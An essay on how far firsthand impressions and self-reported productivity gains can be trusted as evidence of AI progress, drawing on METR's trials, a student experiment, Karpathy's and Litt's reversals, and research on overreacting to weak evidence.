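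People can work much faster with AI without producing much more value, because AI changes which tasks they choose. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code changes. Each takes an hour, so she finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a code change, so she finishes four documents and eight code changes. Her old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a 33% speedup. Her new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a 50% speedup. If she divides her time sensibly, the value of her work rises by between 33% and 50%. She benefits from doing more of the work that AI speeds up, but the extra code changes were not worth enough for her to write them when each took an hour.

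To put a number on value, METR assumes that it equals the square root of documents times code changes, so that an imbalance between them reduces the benefit. The gaps between the measures become much wider when AI speeds up one kind of work a great deal:

| Measure | Code changes 2 times as fast | Code changes 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old day's work | +33% | +67% |
| Value | +41% | +124% |
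| Speed on the new day's work | +50% | +200% |

Someone who estimates how long the past month's work would have taken without AI is estimating the bottom row. For example, an academic might spend a tenth of her week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If the rest of her work is unchanged, her uplift is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x, even if the website does almost nothing for her research. METR calls tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick "Cadillac tasks".

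Data on finished software show a similar gap. IT Brew reports on a study of more than 100,000 developers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School. Agents that write code alongside a developer increased the lines of code by 741% and the number of proposed changes by 65%, but software releases rose by only 20%. The researchers blamed human bottlenecks later in development. Releases are also an imperfect measure of value because some contain more improvements than others, but lines of code clearly overstate the gain.

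In the survey, METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have known about the first trial and corrected their estimates toward the truth, or they may have given it too much weight and overcorrected. Their work may also suit AI less well, or give them less freedom to switch to tasks that suit it better. METR weakly favors the first explanation. The survey can't show which is right, because nobody measured what AI actually did for any of the respondents.

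METR also examined seven people who had reported a gain in value of 10x or more on at least two questions. It found public examples of two people's work and concluded that both were overstating their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions did not fit what it knew about AI agents. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the gain was in quantity, not value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

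The sample was not typical of technical workers either. Only about 2% of recipients responded to METR's emails, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to finish a long survey about it.

### Students who judged AI better after using it

Firsthand use does not always mislead people. In spring 2025, for *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave 211 Middlebury College students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. A week later, all the students took a test without AI and estimated how they would have scored in the other group.

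Access to AI raised scores by 3.9 percentage points. Students who were allowed to use it estimated the effect at 3.0 points, while students who were not allowed to use it estimated that it would have added 25.5. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 8 points, so the first group's accuracy may be partly luck, but the second group's estimate is far too high in any case. More than 80% of students at the college already used AI, so general familiarity with it did not prevent the overestimate.

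The students with access to AI were better placed than METR's developers to judge how much it had helped them. They had used AI to learn a topic and then answered questions about it on their own, which gave them some sense of how much they had retained. The developers never had to face the result of their work without the AI's contribution. But the students' judgment was better only for their own scores. They thought AI had raised other students' scores by 11.2 points, nearly three times the measured effect.

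People can underestimate their progress as well as overestimate it. Right after the learning session, the students with access scored 7.2 points higher on a first test than the others, but they did not rate their own knowledge any higher.

Students who had ChatGPT write their essays got much higher ratings than students without AI, but this advantage had disappeared when they wrote unaided a week later. A student who judged her learning by the first essay would therefore have overestimated it. The result is tentative, because only 9% of the students who used AI had it do the writing.

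### What self-reports can support

A self-reported gain is decent evidence that AI helps only if it is large. The developers in the first trial believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If a worker today overstates hers by the same factor, a reported uplift of 3x means a real one of 2x, and a reported 1.4x means no gain at all. Nobody knows whether the factor is still 1.5 or whether it applies to other kinds of work, so it can't be used to calculate anyone's true uplift.

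Self-reports are more useful for tracking change. If people overstate by a similar factor each time, comparing their answers largely cancels out the error. METR's respondents put the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and they expected 2.5x for March 2027. But the 2025 figure is a recollection, and respondents may have misremembered it in a way that fits a steady rise. METR would like to survey the same people again, which would avoid this problem.

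Anthropic's employees have also reported rising gains. Kwa cites an internal survey from March 2026 with a median of 4x. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the 12x figure that METR heard about in the autumn was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model. These answers did not all come from the same people, but they fit the shift from a slowdown to a probable speedup between METR's two trials. It is reasonable to conclude that AI helps Anthropic's staff more than it did in the spring, but not that it helps them three times as much or that 12x is close to the truth.

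Kwa tries to estimate the gain using output instead of opinions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI doesn't help with the other half. A standard economic model raises each kind of output to the power of its share of time and multiplies the results, so the uplift is 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8x. If AI also uses nearly twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing, the estimate falls to about 2x. Kwa settles on 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

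The calculation still relies on researchers' judgment, because it assumes that they divide their time in the way that best advances their research. Kwa concedes that they may write more code partly because doing so with AI is fun. In the first trial, developers were free to avoid AI whenever it slowed them down, but they mostly used it anyway.

### A randomized test of one's own work

The lawyer can run a small version of METR's trial herself. Before each suitable task, she writes down what a finished result must include and how long she expects the task to take by hand. Then she flips a coin to decide whether to use AI. She has to flip for every task of the chosen kind, including those she would hate to do by hand. If she could not bear to do some of them without AI, she should exclude those in advance and remember that her result does not cover them.

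Her log should include the time she spends writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and correcting mistakes that surface later. She then divides each task's actual time by her forecast for doing it by hand and compares the typical ratio in the two groups. If tasks by hand took 1.2 times the forecast and tasks with AI took 0.9 times, AI cut her time by 25%. Dividing by the forecast corrects for one group getting harder tasks by chance. In METR's first trial, the raw averages showed a 34% slowdown, partly because the AI group's tasks were slightly harder. After adjusting for difficulty, the slowdown was 19%.

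The number of tasks she needs depends on how large an effect she is looking for. If her times vary as much as those in METR's first trial, and AI in truth makes no difference, then 95% of such tests would give a result within these ranges:

| Number of tasks | Apparent effect of AI on time |
|---|---|
| 20 | 42% less to 72% more |
| 40 | 32% less to 47% more |
| 80 | 24% less to 31% more |
| 246 | 14% less to 17% more |

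About 25 tasks would give her a good chance of detecting a true 2x uplift, and fewer would be enough for 3x. Detecting a 20% saving would take around 240 tasks, which is more than most people will ever record. She can therefore use a month of coin flips to test for the large gains enthusiasts report, but not for the modest ones the first trial's developers believed in.

A test of single tasks also leaves out the value of being able to choose different work. To include it, she could flip the coin once a week, do whatever seems most useful under that week's rule, and ask a colleague who doesn't know the rule to rate what she produced. She would need many weeks, because each week is only one observation. If she cannot go without AI that long, she can compare two models instead, as METR did in its pilot.

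Before she adds up her log, she should write down how much time she thinks AI has saved her. The difference between this guess and the measured result is a rough estimate of her bias. When a new model comes out and she feels faster again, she can discount the feeling by about that much until she has time to repeat the test.

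## Experts who reversed their view after using new tools

By the time METR reported on its second developer trial in February 2026, many programmers had already decided from their own use that coding agents had become much better around the end of 2025. One was Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, who had said publicly two months earlier that agents didn't work. The mathematician Daniel Litt also changed his mind that winter about whether AI would soon write first-rate research papers, a question he had bet on.

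### Karpathy and coding agents

In October 2025, Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the industry's predictions were too optimistic. People were calling 2025 the year of agents, but he thought agents would take a decade. He had just spent over a month writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a simple version of ChatGPT from start to finish. Agents kept trying to add a standard component he had deliberately left out, along with safeguards he didn't need. He called them "not net useful" for that project and preferred autocomplete, where the model only finishes code he has begun. His ten-year estimate was a much looser judgment, based on about 15 years of watching people make predictions about AI and his sense that the remaining problems would take that long.

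In late December, Andrej Karpathy posted that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* summarizes his January notes, which say that he did about 80% of his coding by hand and 20% with agents in November, and the reverse in December. He called this the biggest change to his way of working in about two decades. In February, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted another post, in which Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks". His example, reported in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, was a video analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes. He thought it would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

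Karpathy kept more of his October view than the headlines suggest. In January he still complained that agents bloat code, writing 1,000 lines where 100 would do, and that they build on wrong assumptions without checking them. In February he still thought they needed human direction, judgment and taste. In October he was already using Claude and Codex daily and found them good at routine code and helpful in a programming language he barely knew, although The Decoder's headline describes him as calling agents useless that month. As Willison (2025) noticed at the time, Karpathy was also using a demanding definition of "agent", something like an employee or an intern. His later praise was for agents that write code, a much narrower job.

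### Other explanations for the change

Better models could have produced Karpathy's report, but so could extra time to experiment over the holidays, since someone who learns to use agents well will get more out of the same model. Novelty is a poor explanation, because he already used agents daily in October and was still praising them in late February. In *There's Beauty in AI*, the programmer Thorsten Ball describes a change of mind that came partly from learning. For two years he thought of language models as slot machines. Then he tried a better autocomplete tool and trained a model on his own examples, which he says changed his view of the technology more than the previous two years had.

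The software around the models was improving too. Karpathy thought that in December the models' intelligence had advanced further than the tools and integrations. He can judge this better than most users, but he was not comparing old and new models in the same software.

His choice of tasks is a more serious problem. He based his October verdict largely on nanochat, where the code was unusual and he cared how every part was arranged. A dashboard is closer to the routine work he had already said agents did well. The shift from 20% to 80% is better evidence because it covers all his coding, but it could also reflect a change in the projects he took on. Karpathy said the main effect of agents was that he took on projects he would previously have skipped. If agents wrote most of the code for those projects, their share would have risen even if he had handled his older kinds of work as before.

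METR's measurements of the same models moved in the same direction. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November. A month earlier, it had estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to over 20, so the result is consistent with either steady progress or a sudden jump. METR's late-2025 trial was missing tasks, so it couldn't settle the question either.

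Steady progress can still change habits suddenly. Suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand. Instructing an agent and checking its work takes her 30 minutes, and if the agent fails, she has to do the whole task herself. Using the agent then saves time on average only if it succeeds more than half the time. At a success rate of 45%, the task takes her 63 minutes on average, and at 55% it takes 57. An improvement of ten percentage points is enough for her to go from giving the agent none of these tasks to giving it all of them, though she saves only three minutes on each. Karpathy's switch is therefore good evidence that agents had passed the break-even point for much of his work, but weaker evidence that they saved him a lot of time or that AI progress had sped up.

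A likelihood ratio can show how much an expert's report should change someone's belief, though the numbers here are only illustrative. Take the claim that agents could do far more of an expert programmer's work in December than in October. Suppose Karpathy had a 60% chance of reporting such a change if the claim is true, and a 15% chance if it is false, since holidays, better software or different projects could also lead him to report one. The ratio is 4, so someone who gave the claim a 30% probability should move to about 63%. The same report is much weaker evidence that AI will carry out most AI research by the end of 2028. If the report is only 1.2 times as likely when that claim is true as when it is false, someone at 20% should move to about 23%.

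### Heavy users who disagreed

Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds risk models for lenders and relies heavily on AI-written code, reported the opposite trend. In *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse* (IEEE Spectrum, January 2026), Twiss wrote that most models had plateaued during 2025 and had more recently begun to decline. One test used a program that failed because its data was missing a column. Older models usually helped find the problem, while GPT-5 produced code that ran without an error but gave meaningless results.

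Twiss and Karpathy described much the same change. Karpathy also wrote that agents now made fewer simple syntax errors and more subtle conceptual ones. He could accept that because he was reading the code closely and working on his own projects. A lender could lose a lot of money before anyone noticed that its code was miscalculating risk, whereas a crash would only be a nuisance. GPT-5 also dates from August 2025, so that test is weak evidence about the later models that changed Karpathy's mind.

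Disagreement continued into 2026. In the May talk *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) dates the "inflection point" to November 2025. In an online discussion of the talk, one user suspected that the idea was partly marketing, because the latest models still struggled to build a game. Another placed the big change for security researchers in spring 2026. All of them could be right about their own work, since agents would become worth using at different times for different tasks.

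Their reports are not independent, however. Willison discussed Karpathy's interview in October and quoted his reversal in February. Ball started following enthusiastic AI users and wondered what such smart people saw that he was missing. Someone who switches to agents after reading Karpathy has tried them herself, so her report adds some evidence. But she expected success, and if the trial had gone badly, she might have blamed herself and posted nothing. A summary such as *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes via Simon Willison* (sahilds1, 2026) only repeats Willison's impression.

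### Litt's bet on AI-written mathematics

In March 2025, Litt made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, cofounder of the AI training company Mechanize. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms. Besiroglu wins if the best models of March 2030 can write number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without detailed guidance and for at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt, who is the judge, later added that the models must be able to do it repeatedly, though an autonomous proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis would be enough on its own. He gave Besiroglu odds of 3 to 1, which make sense only if he thought AI had at most a 25% chance.

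Litt followed AI closely but remained cautious. In July 2025, after AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Willison (2025) quoted him as saying that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. In an interview with Epoch AI, which Alberto (2026) dates to January 2026, Litt said models could solve problems about as hard as a contest problem that a strong student could solve in a couple of hours. He doubted that they had raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two, and he thought people were probably misreporting how much AI helped them. METR's first trial supports his view about misreporting.

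The next month, mathematicians ran a test called First Proof, publishing ten problems they had solved while keeping the solutions secret. They released the problems on February 5 and planned to reveal the solutions on February 13, according to Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026). Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct, as did six of Google DeepMind's, though one of those six was disputed. Litt told the magazine that the results were better than he had expected.

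That same month, Litt wrote that he now expected to lose the bet. In the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he says he had been moving his timelines gradually for a year. He wrote because he realized he had misjudged the models that already existed, an error he thought showed more in the mood of his comments than in their content. Litt is a careful expert who had used these tools and still underestimated them, perhaps partly because of his specialty. He had told Epoch AI that in algebraic geometry, a model asked to search for interesting examples failed essentially every time.

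### Where the bet stood after the results of 2026

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Litt, who helped check the proof, calls the disproof the first autonomous AI result that he finds exciting in itself in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). In the same paper, the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that he would have recommended it to the *Annals* without hesitation. Results on fixed tests were less dramatic. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Castelvecchi (2026) reports that the best model scored 6 out of 10 in a second round of First Proof in June.

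In October, OpenAI released about 720 mathematical manuscripts at once. Zvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that a single model tried about 4,000 open problems, mostly from one prompt each, and used about three hours of computing per solution. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

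These results meet the terms of Litt's bet to different degrees:

| Term of the bet | Unit distance, May | OpenAI's release, October | Riemann hypothesis, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | No, but the proof uses it | Some of the results | Yes |
| *Annals* quality | Yes, according to Gowers | Probably, for the best results | As a result, but not as a readable paper |
| No detailed guidance | Yes | Mostly | No |
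| Repeatable | One result | Yes | One result |
| At most $100,000 each | Not public | Probably | Not public |

The Riemann proof does not count as the autonomous one Litt had in mind, because Alpöge chose the central line of attack. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared him to a skillful jockey on a very fast horse. The October release comes closest to meeting the bet's terms. Litt is unlikely to win on cost, since Alberto reports that ten earlier OpenAI results took about $2,000 of computing in total. Litt had also promised to favor Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear. Besiroglu will very probably win, though neither man appears to have announced a settlement by early December 2026.

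Litt has already lost a different bet. Zvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Matt Schwartz won $200 from a December 2024 bet in which Litt wagered, at even odds, that no one would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026. Almost any mathematician would have thought Litt's side was a good bet. Just 35 days before the proof was announced, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested that a proof might come in 2050.

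Litt could lose his bet with Besiroglu and still keep some of his beliefs, since he had described the bet as an imperfect stand-in for whether AI is better than top mathematicians at research. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026) explains why such stand-ins are failing: proving important theorems used to require thinking like a mathematician, so people treated one as a sign of the other. In September, Litt discussed with Li what he thought models still lacked, including the ability to build theories and find the right questions (Li and Litt, 2026, *Daniel Litt*). In an excerpt published by traeai (2026), Litt describes asking Codex to find recent conjectures in algebraic geometry and prove them. Within an hour he had three papers, which he called correct but "quite bad".

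Some mathematicians took a similar view of the Riemann proof. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł, who objects that mathematics is about why something is true and that the proof does not explain why. James Maynard thinks the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it.

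### When use gives earlier information than tests

Karpathy changed how he worked within weeks of the new models' release, while METR's trial took months and was inconclusive. He noticed the change quickly because he wrote code every day and knew how the previous agents handled it. In January he guessed that at least a tenth of engineers were going through something similar, while only a few percent of the public were aware of it. For those few months, a programmer's report was probably the best evidence available about coding agents, though for a lawyer it was mainly a reason to rerun her own test on the new models.

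In mathematics, the order was reversed. Litt's own use made him pessimistic in January, and a published test showed him in February that he had been too pessimistic. Nobody outside OpenAI could have learned about the unit distance result from firsthand use, because the company had not released the model. Use gives early information only about released models, and only to people who can judge the work that the models have recently become able to do in their field. The journalist Jesse Singal writes in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who "Debunked" The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* that daily use of Claude has made him less sympathetic to AI skeptics. But when a critic claimed to have found a flaw in the Riemann proof, he relied on the experts who had checked it.

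### Putting a view on record

Karpathy's October interview makes his later praise more informative, because it shows that he doesn't praise every new model. Suppose a commentator who greets each release with excitement would announce a breakthrough with 90% probability if agents had greatly improved and 60% if they hadn't. That likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise someone's belief that agents had greatly improved from 30% to only 39%, compared with 63% after Karpathy's report. However, news outlets are more likely to cover a famous skeptic's conversion than a skeptic who tries the new model and remains unimpressed, so readers who see only the conversions will overestimate how many experts changed their minds.

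A record of predictions also guards against hindsight. In July 2026, Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem almost 90 years old, by finding a counterexample. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg, quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, said this hadn't changed his view of AI because it was exactly what he would have expected. That may be true, but it is hard to check without a prediction from before July.

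A bet forces people to say what would prove them wrong. Tamay Besiroglu was once on the skeptical side. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he and Matthew Barnett offered even odds that AI would pass no more than one of several milestones by January 2026. One of the two later wrote on Manifold that his timelines had been too long. He also hadn't noticed that they would lose unless progress slowed considerably from existing trends. He might never have discovered that second mistake without agreed milestones.

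When Gowers first heard about the unit distance result, on a video call, he thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting his view of the world and wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it. He could imagine a model finding a counterexample by trying many things until one worked, even if it still lacked some essential abilities, but a proof seemed to require a major new idea. He therefore thought a proof would have been much stronger evidence of a model's abilities. By that reasoning, the Riemann proof six months later should have changed his view much more than the unit distance result did, even after allowing for Alpöge's part in it.

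## Reading one release as a change of trend

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. Many people expected as big a leap as GPT-4 had been. When GPT-5 looked like a smaller step, several well-known publications asked whether AI progress was running out. By the following spring, many people in AI were asking whether progress had sped up. Both times, people treated single releases as evidence that the trend had changed.

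### The verdicts on GPT-5

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* lists pessimistic press reactions to GPT-5. New Scientist wrote that the model's modest gains suggested a slowdown, the New Yorker asked whether AI might not get much better than this, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Alex Wilkins, who wrote the New Scientist article, argued that on many standard tests GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4's over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which tests he meant, one of his two examples was MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

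MMLU, like most tests, has a maximum score. If one model raises the record from 45% to 85%, its successor can add at most 15 points. Gains shrink near the top of a test whether or not progress is slowing, so smaller gains there are very weak evidence of a slowdown.

Obsolete's main objection is that critics measured GPT-5 against rival models that were a few months old, but remembered GPT-4 as a leap over GPT-3, which was 34 months older. On one combined set of tests, GPT-4 scores 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scores 69. Anyone who had tried the models in between had already seen most of that improvement by August, so for them GPT-5 was only a small further improvement.

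### What the measures showed

METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 137 minutes for GPT-5. A commenter in an online thread by tdko said it would have been 161 minutes without spurious failures. OpenAI's o3, released in April, had a horizon of 92 minutes, so GPT-5 should have scored about the same if progress had stopped then. METR's long-run trend, a doubling every seven months, implied about 133 minutes, and a faster doubling every four months implied about 175. GPT-5 was therefore disappointing only to people who expected the faster trend. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* lists it among four models that were one to three months ahead of the seven-month trend.

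Epoch AI, a research group, combines about 40 tests into an index of AI capabilities. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on it, compared with 147.1 for o3, a gain of about 0.8 points a month. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that GPT-5 was exactly on the existing trend, even though the public saw it as a flop.

That trend had also become steeper. Epoch AI checked four measures for acceleration and found it in three, around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML, showed steady progress throughout. Most of the available evidence suggests that progress was the fastest it had been when critics were announcing a slowdown.

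Evidence from the next six months counted against their conclusion. By March 5, 2026, Epoch's index had risen to 158.6, a gain of about 1.2 points a month since GPT-5. In February, even the low end of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, more than twice GPT-5's horizon. The seven-month trend would have predicted only about 4 hours.

### The pessimists' best argument

The pessimists had a better argument than test scores, based on where the gains were coming from. Much of the improvement up to GPT-4 came from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Companies track this with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity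 As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss was barely lower for GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4.

People who said in 2025 that pretraining had stalled were therefore largely right about OpenAI. Nearly all its progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from letting models reason for longer. It was reasonable to expect these gains to run out, because the later training works best where a computer can check the answer, and longer reasoning costs more for every question. Wiblin himself argued in January 2026 that more than half of the gains in 2025 might have come from using more computing power per question. If that continued, AI would eventually cost more than the people it was supposed to replace.

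GPT-5 was good evidence that pretraining had stalled. If OpenAI had had a much better pretrained model, it would probably have used it for its most anticipated release. But GPT-5 was poor evidence that AI progress as a whole had stalled, because other methods were still producing gains on schedule. The pessimists' case also depended on pretraining staying stalled, and it began to improve again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026.

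Some of the pessimism had less to do with evidence. *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (Piper, December 2025) reviewed predictions for the year and noted how strikingly badly those based on "vibes" had done. Piper thinks people who dislike AI tend to assume it must be incompetent or useless. This is motivated reasoning, but it would be unfair to accuse everyone who doubted GPT-5 of it, since the doubts about pretraining were well founded.

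### Why weak evidence moves people too far

One release is usually a weak signal about what AI will do years later. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones.

In Augenblick and colleagues' first experiment, a computer chose between two decks of cards with equal probability. The green deck had more spades than diamonds, and the purple deck had the reverse proportions. Each of the 500 participants saw one card from the chosen deck and stated the chance that the deck was green or purple. If 55% of the green deck was spades, for example, a spade meant a 55% chance of green. The researchers varied the proportions to create 16 strengths of evidence, and the strongest should have moved people from 50% to about 95%. In earlier experiments of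 this kind, a single card should always have moved people to at least 60%, and most of those experiments had found that people react too little.

Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, but they did not distinguish enough between weak and strong cards. To compare them, Augenblick and colleagues define a signal's strength as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so that the strengths of independent signals can be added. Participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. A simple formula fits the average answers:

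perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

For someone who starts at 50%, it implies these beliefs:

| Likelihood ratio of the card | Correct belief | Typical belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 51% | 52% |
| 1.2 | 55% | 56% |
| 1.8 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 75% | 72% |
| 9 | 90% | 83% |
| 19 | 95% | 88% |

The error changes sign at a card that should move someone from 50% to 64%, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

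Overreacting to one very weak card adds only a percentage point of error, but news about AI arrives almost daily. Twenty independent pieces of news as weak as the card in the top row, all pointing the same way, should move someone from 50% to 69%. If she overweights each as much as the participants did, she ends up at 82%. People may also seek out the wrong news. In another part of the experiment, described in a 2023 version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy cards before guessing, and the participants bought too many weak cards and too few strong ones.

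The pattern also appeared when another 500 participants, all basketball fans, estimated a team's chance of winning a hypothetical game. A basket that gives a team the lead affects its chance of winning much more in the fourth quarter than in the first. The fans overreacted to early baskets and underreacted to late ones, with the switch in the third quarter.

Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people usually know which way a piece of news should move their beliefs but have only a rough idea of how far. Because they don't fully trust their own estimate, they shift it toward the strength of typical news, which makes weak news seem stronger and strong news seem weaker. As this explanation predicts, the errors were larger among participants whose answers were more erratic, and they shrank with practice.

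The theory applies less neatly to GPT-5, because people disagreed about whether it was evidence of faster or slower progress. A model exactly on trend is bad news to someone who hoped for a sudden jump in capability, but good news to someone who expected progress to stall. A release also has many features to weigh, including its price, timing and name. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* presents a later model of belief updating in which neglecting one feature of the evidence produces the same pattern, but the pattern can fail when people neglect several.

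### A test for changing one's mind too much

In the card experiment, the researchers could calculate the right answer, but nobody can do that for the claim that AI will carry out most AI research by the end of 2028. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that doesn't need the right answer. It relies on the idea that a rational person changes her mind only when she learns something, so on average her uncertainty should fall as her beliefs move.

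One measure of a person's uncertainty about a yes-or-no claim is p(1 − p), where p is the probability she gives it. Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and zero when p is 0% or 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in that probability. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence she receives.

In the proof, p is her present belief and q is her next belief. A rational person's next belief must on average equal her present one, so the expected value of (q − p)² is the average of q² minus p². The expected fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) minus the average of q(1 − q), which is also the average of q² minus p².

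For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses is 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss lands tails, the belief drops to zero and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the belief rises to 50% and then moves to 0% or 100% after the second toss, a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

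Suppose someone gives the claim about AI research a 30% chance in July 2025, lowers it to 10% after GPT-5, and raises it to 40% the next spring. Her movement is 0.2² + 0.3², or 0.13, and her uncertainty has risen from 0.21 to 0.24. She has changed her mind a lot and ended up less certain than she began, which suggests she overreacted at least once.

Her two moves don't prove that she was irrational, because she may have received strong evidence against the claim and then strong evidence for it. A rational person at 30% has at most a 78% chance of ever falling to 10%, and from there at most a 25% chance of ever climbing to 40%, so up to 19% of rational people could make both moves. She can learn more by checking whether the evidence was strong enough to justify each move. To justify the first, GPT-5's results had to be almost four times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, which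 is hard to defend for a model that was on trend. The second required evidence six times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, though part of that move may only have corrected the first.

The test is weak for one person and one question. Someone who starts at 50% would have to swing by 30 percentage points about 30 times before Augenblick and Rabin's method could reject rationality with 95% confidence. The test is much more powerful across many people and questions. In data from over 3,000 forecasters on nearly 300 geopolitical questions, beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved a lot on one question also tended to do so on others, so overreaction may be partly a personal habit.

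The test also requires probabilities for a fixed event. It doesn't work on someone's expected date for AGI, because any series of expected dates could be rational given some possible stream of evidence. People who want to check themselves for overreaction need to record their probability of AGI by a certain year.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler used the same equation to look for their pattern in markets. They couldn't observe how strong each piece of news was there, so they assumed that news is usually weak when the outcome is far off and strong when it is close. Their data covered about 260,000 sporting events on a betting exchange and roughly 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In both markets, the probabilities implied by prices moved too much early on. In the last two weeks before an option expired, they moved by about the right amount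 or too little. Prices reflect traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs, but the traders had real money at stake, unlike most people who comment on AI.

### Wiblin's review of the evidence for acceleration

In January, Wiblin (2026) published an explanation of why people's timelines had lengthened. Opinion was already shifting back, and he later said it might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published. In July, he went through seven pieces of evidence about whether AI was speeding up and counted only what had surprised him. For example, METR's time horizons were doubling every four months, but he had expected that, so it did not change his view.

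Wiblin's discussion of Claude Mythos, a large Anthropic model from spring 2026, shows the same problem as GPT-5 in reverse. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in three. If that pace had continued, AGI would have arrived in half the time. But over the next two months, progress returned to its earlier rate, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. Wiblin thinks Mythos was ahead of trend mainly because it was unusually big, perhaps five times the size of its predecessors. Companies will probably build such models only every year or two. Todd adds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch's public index. The jump was weak evidence of a lasting change, because a single larger model would produce a jump whether or not research had sped up.

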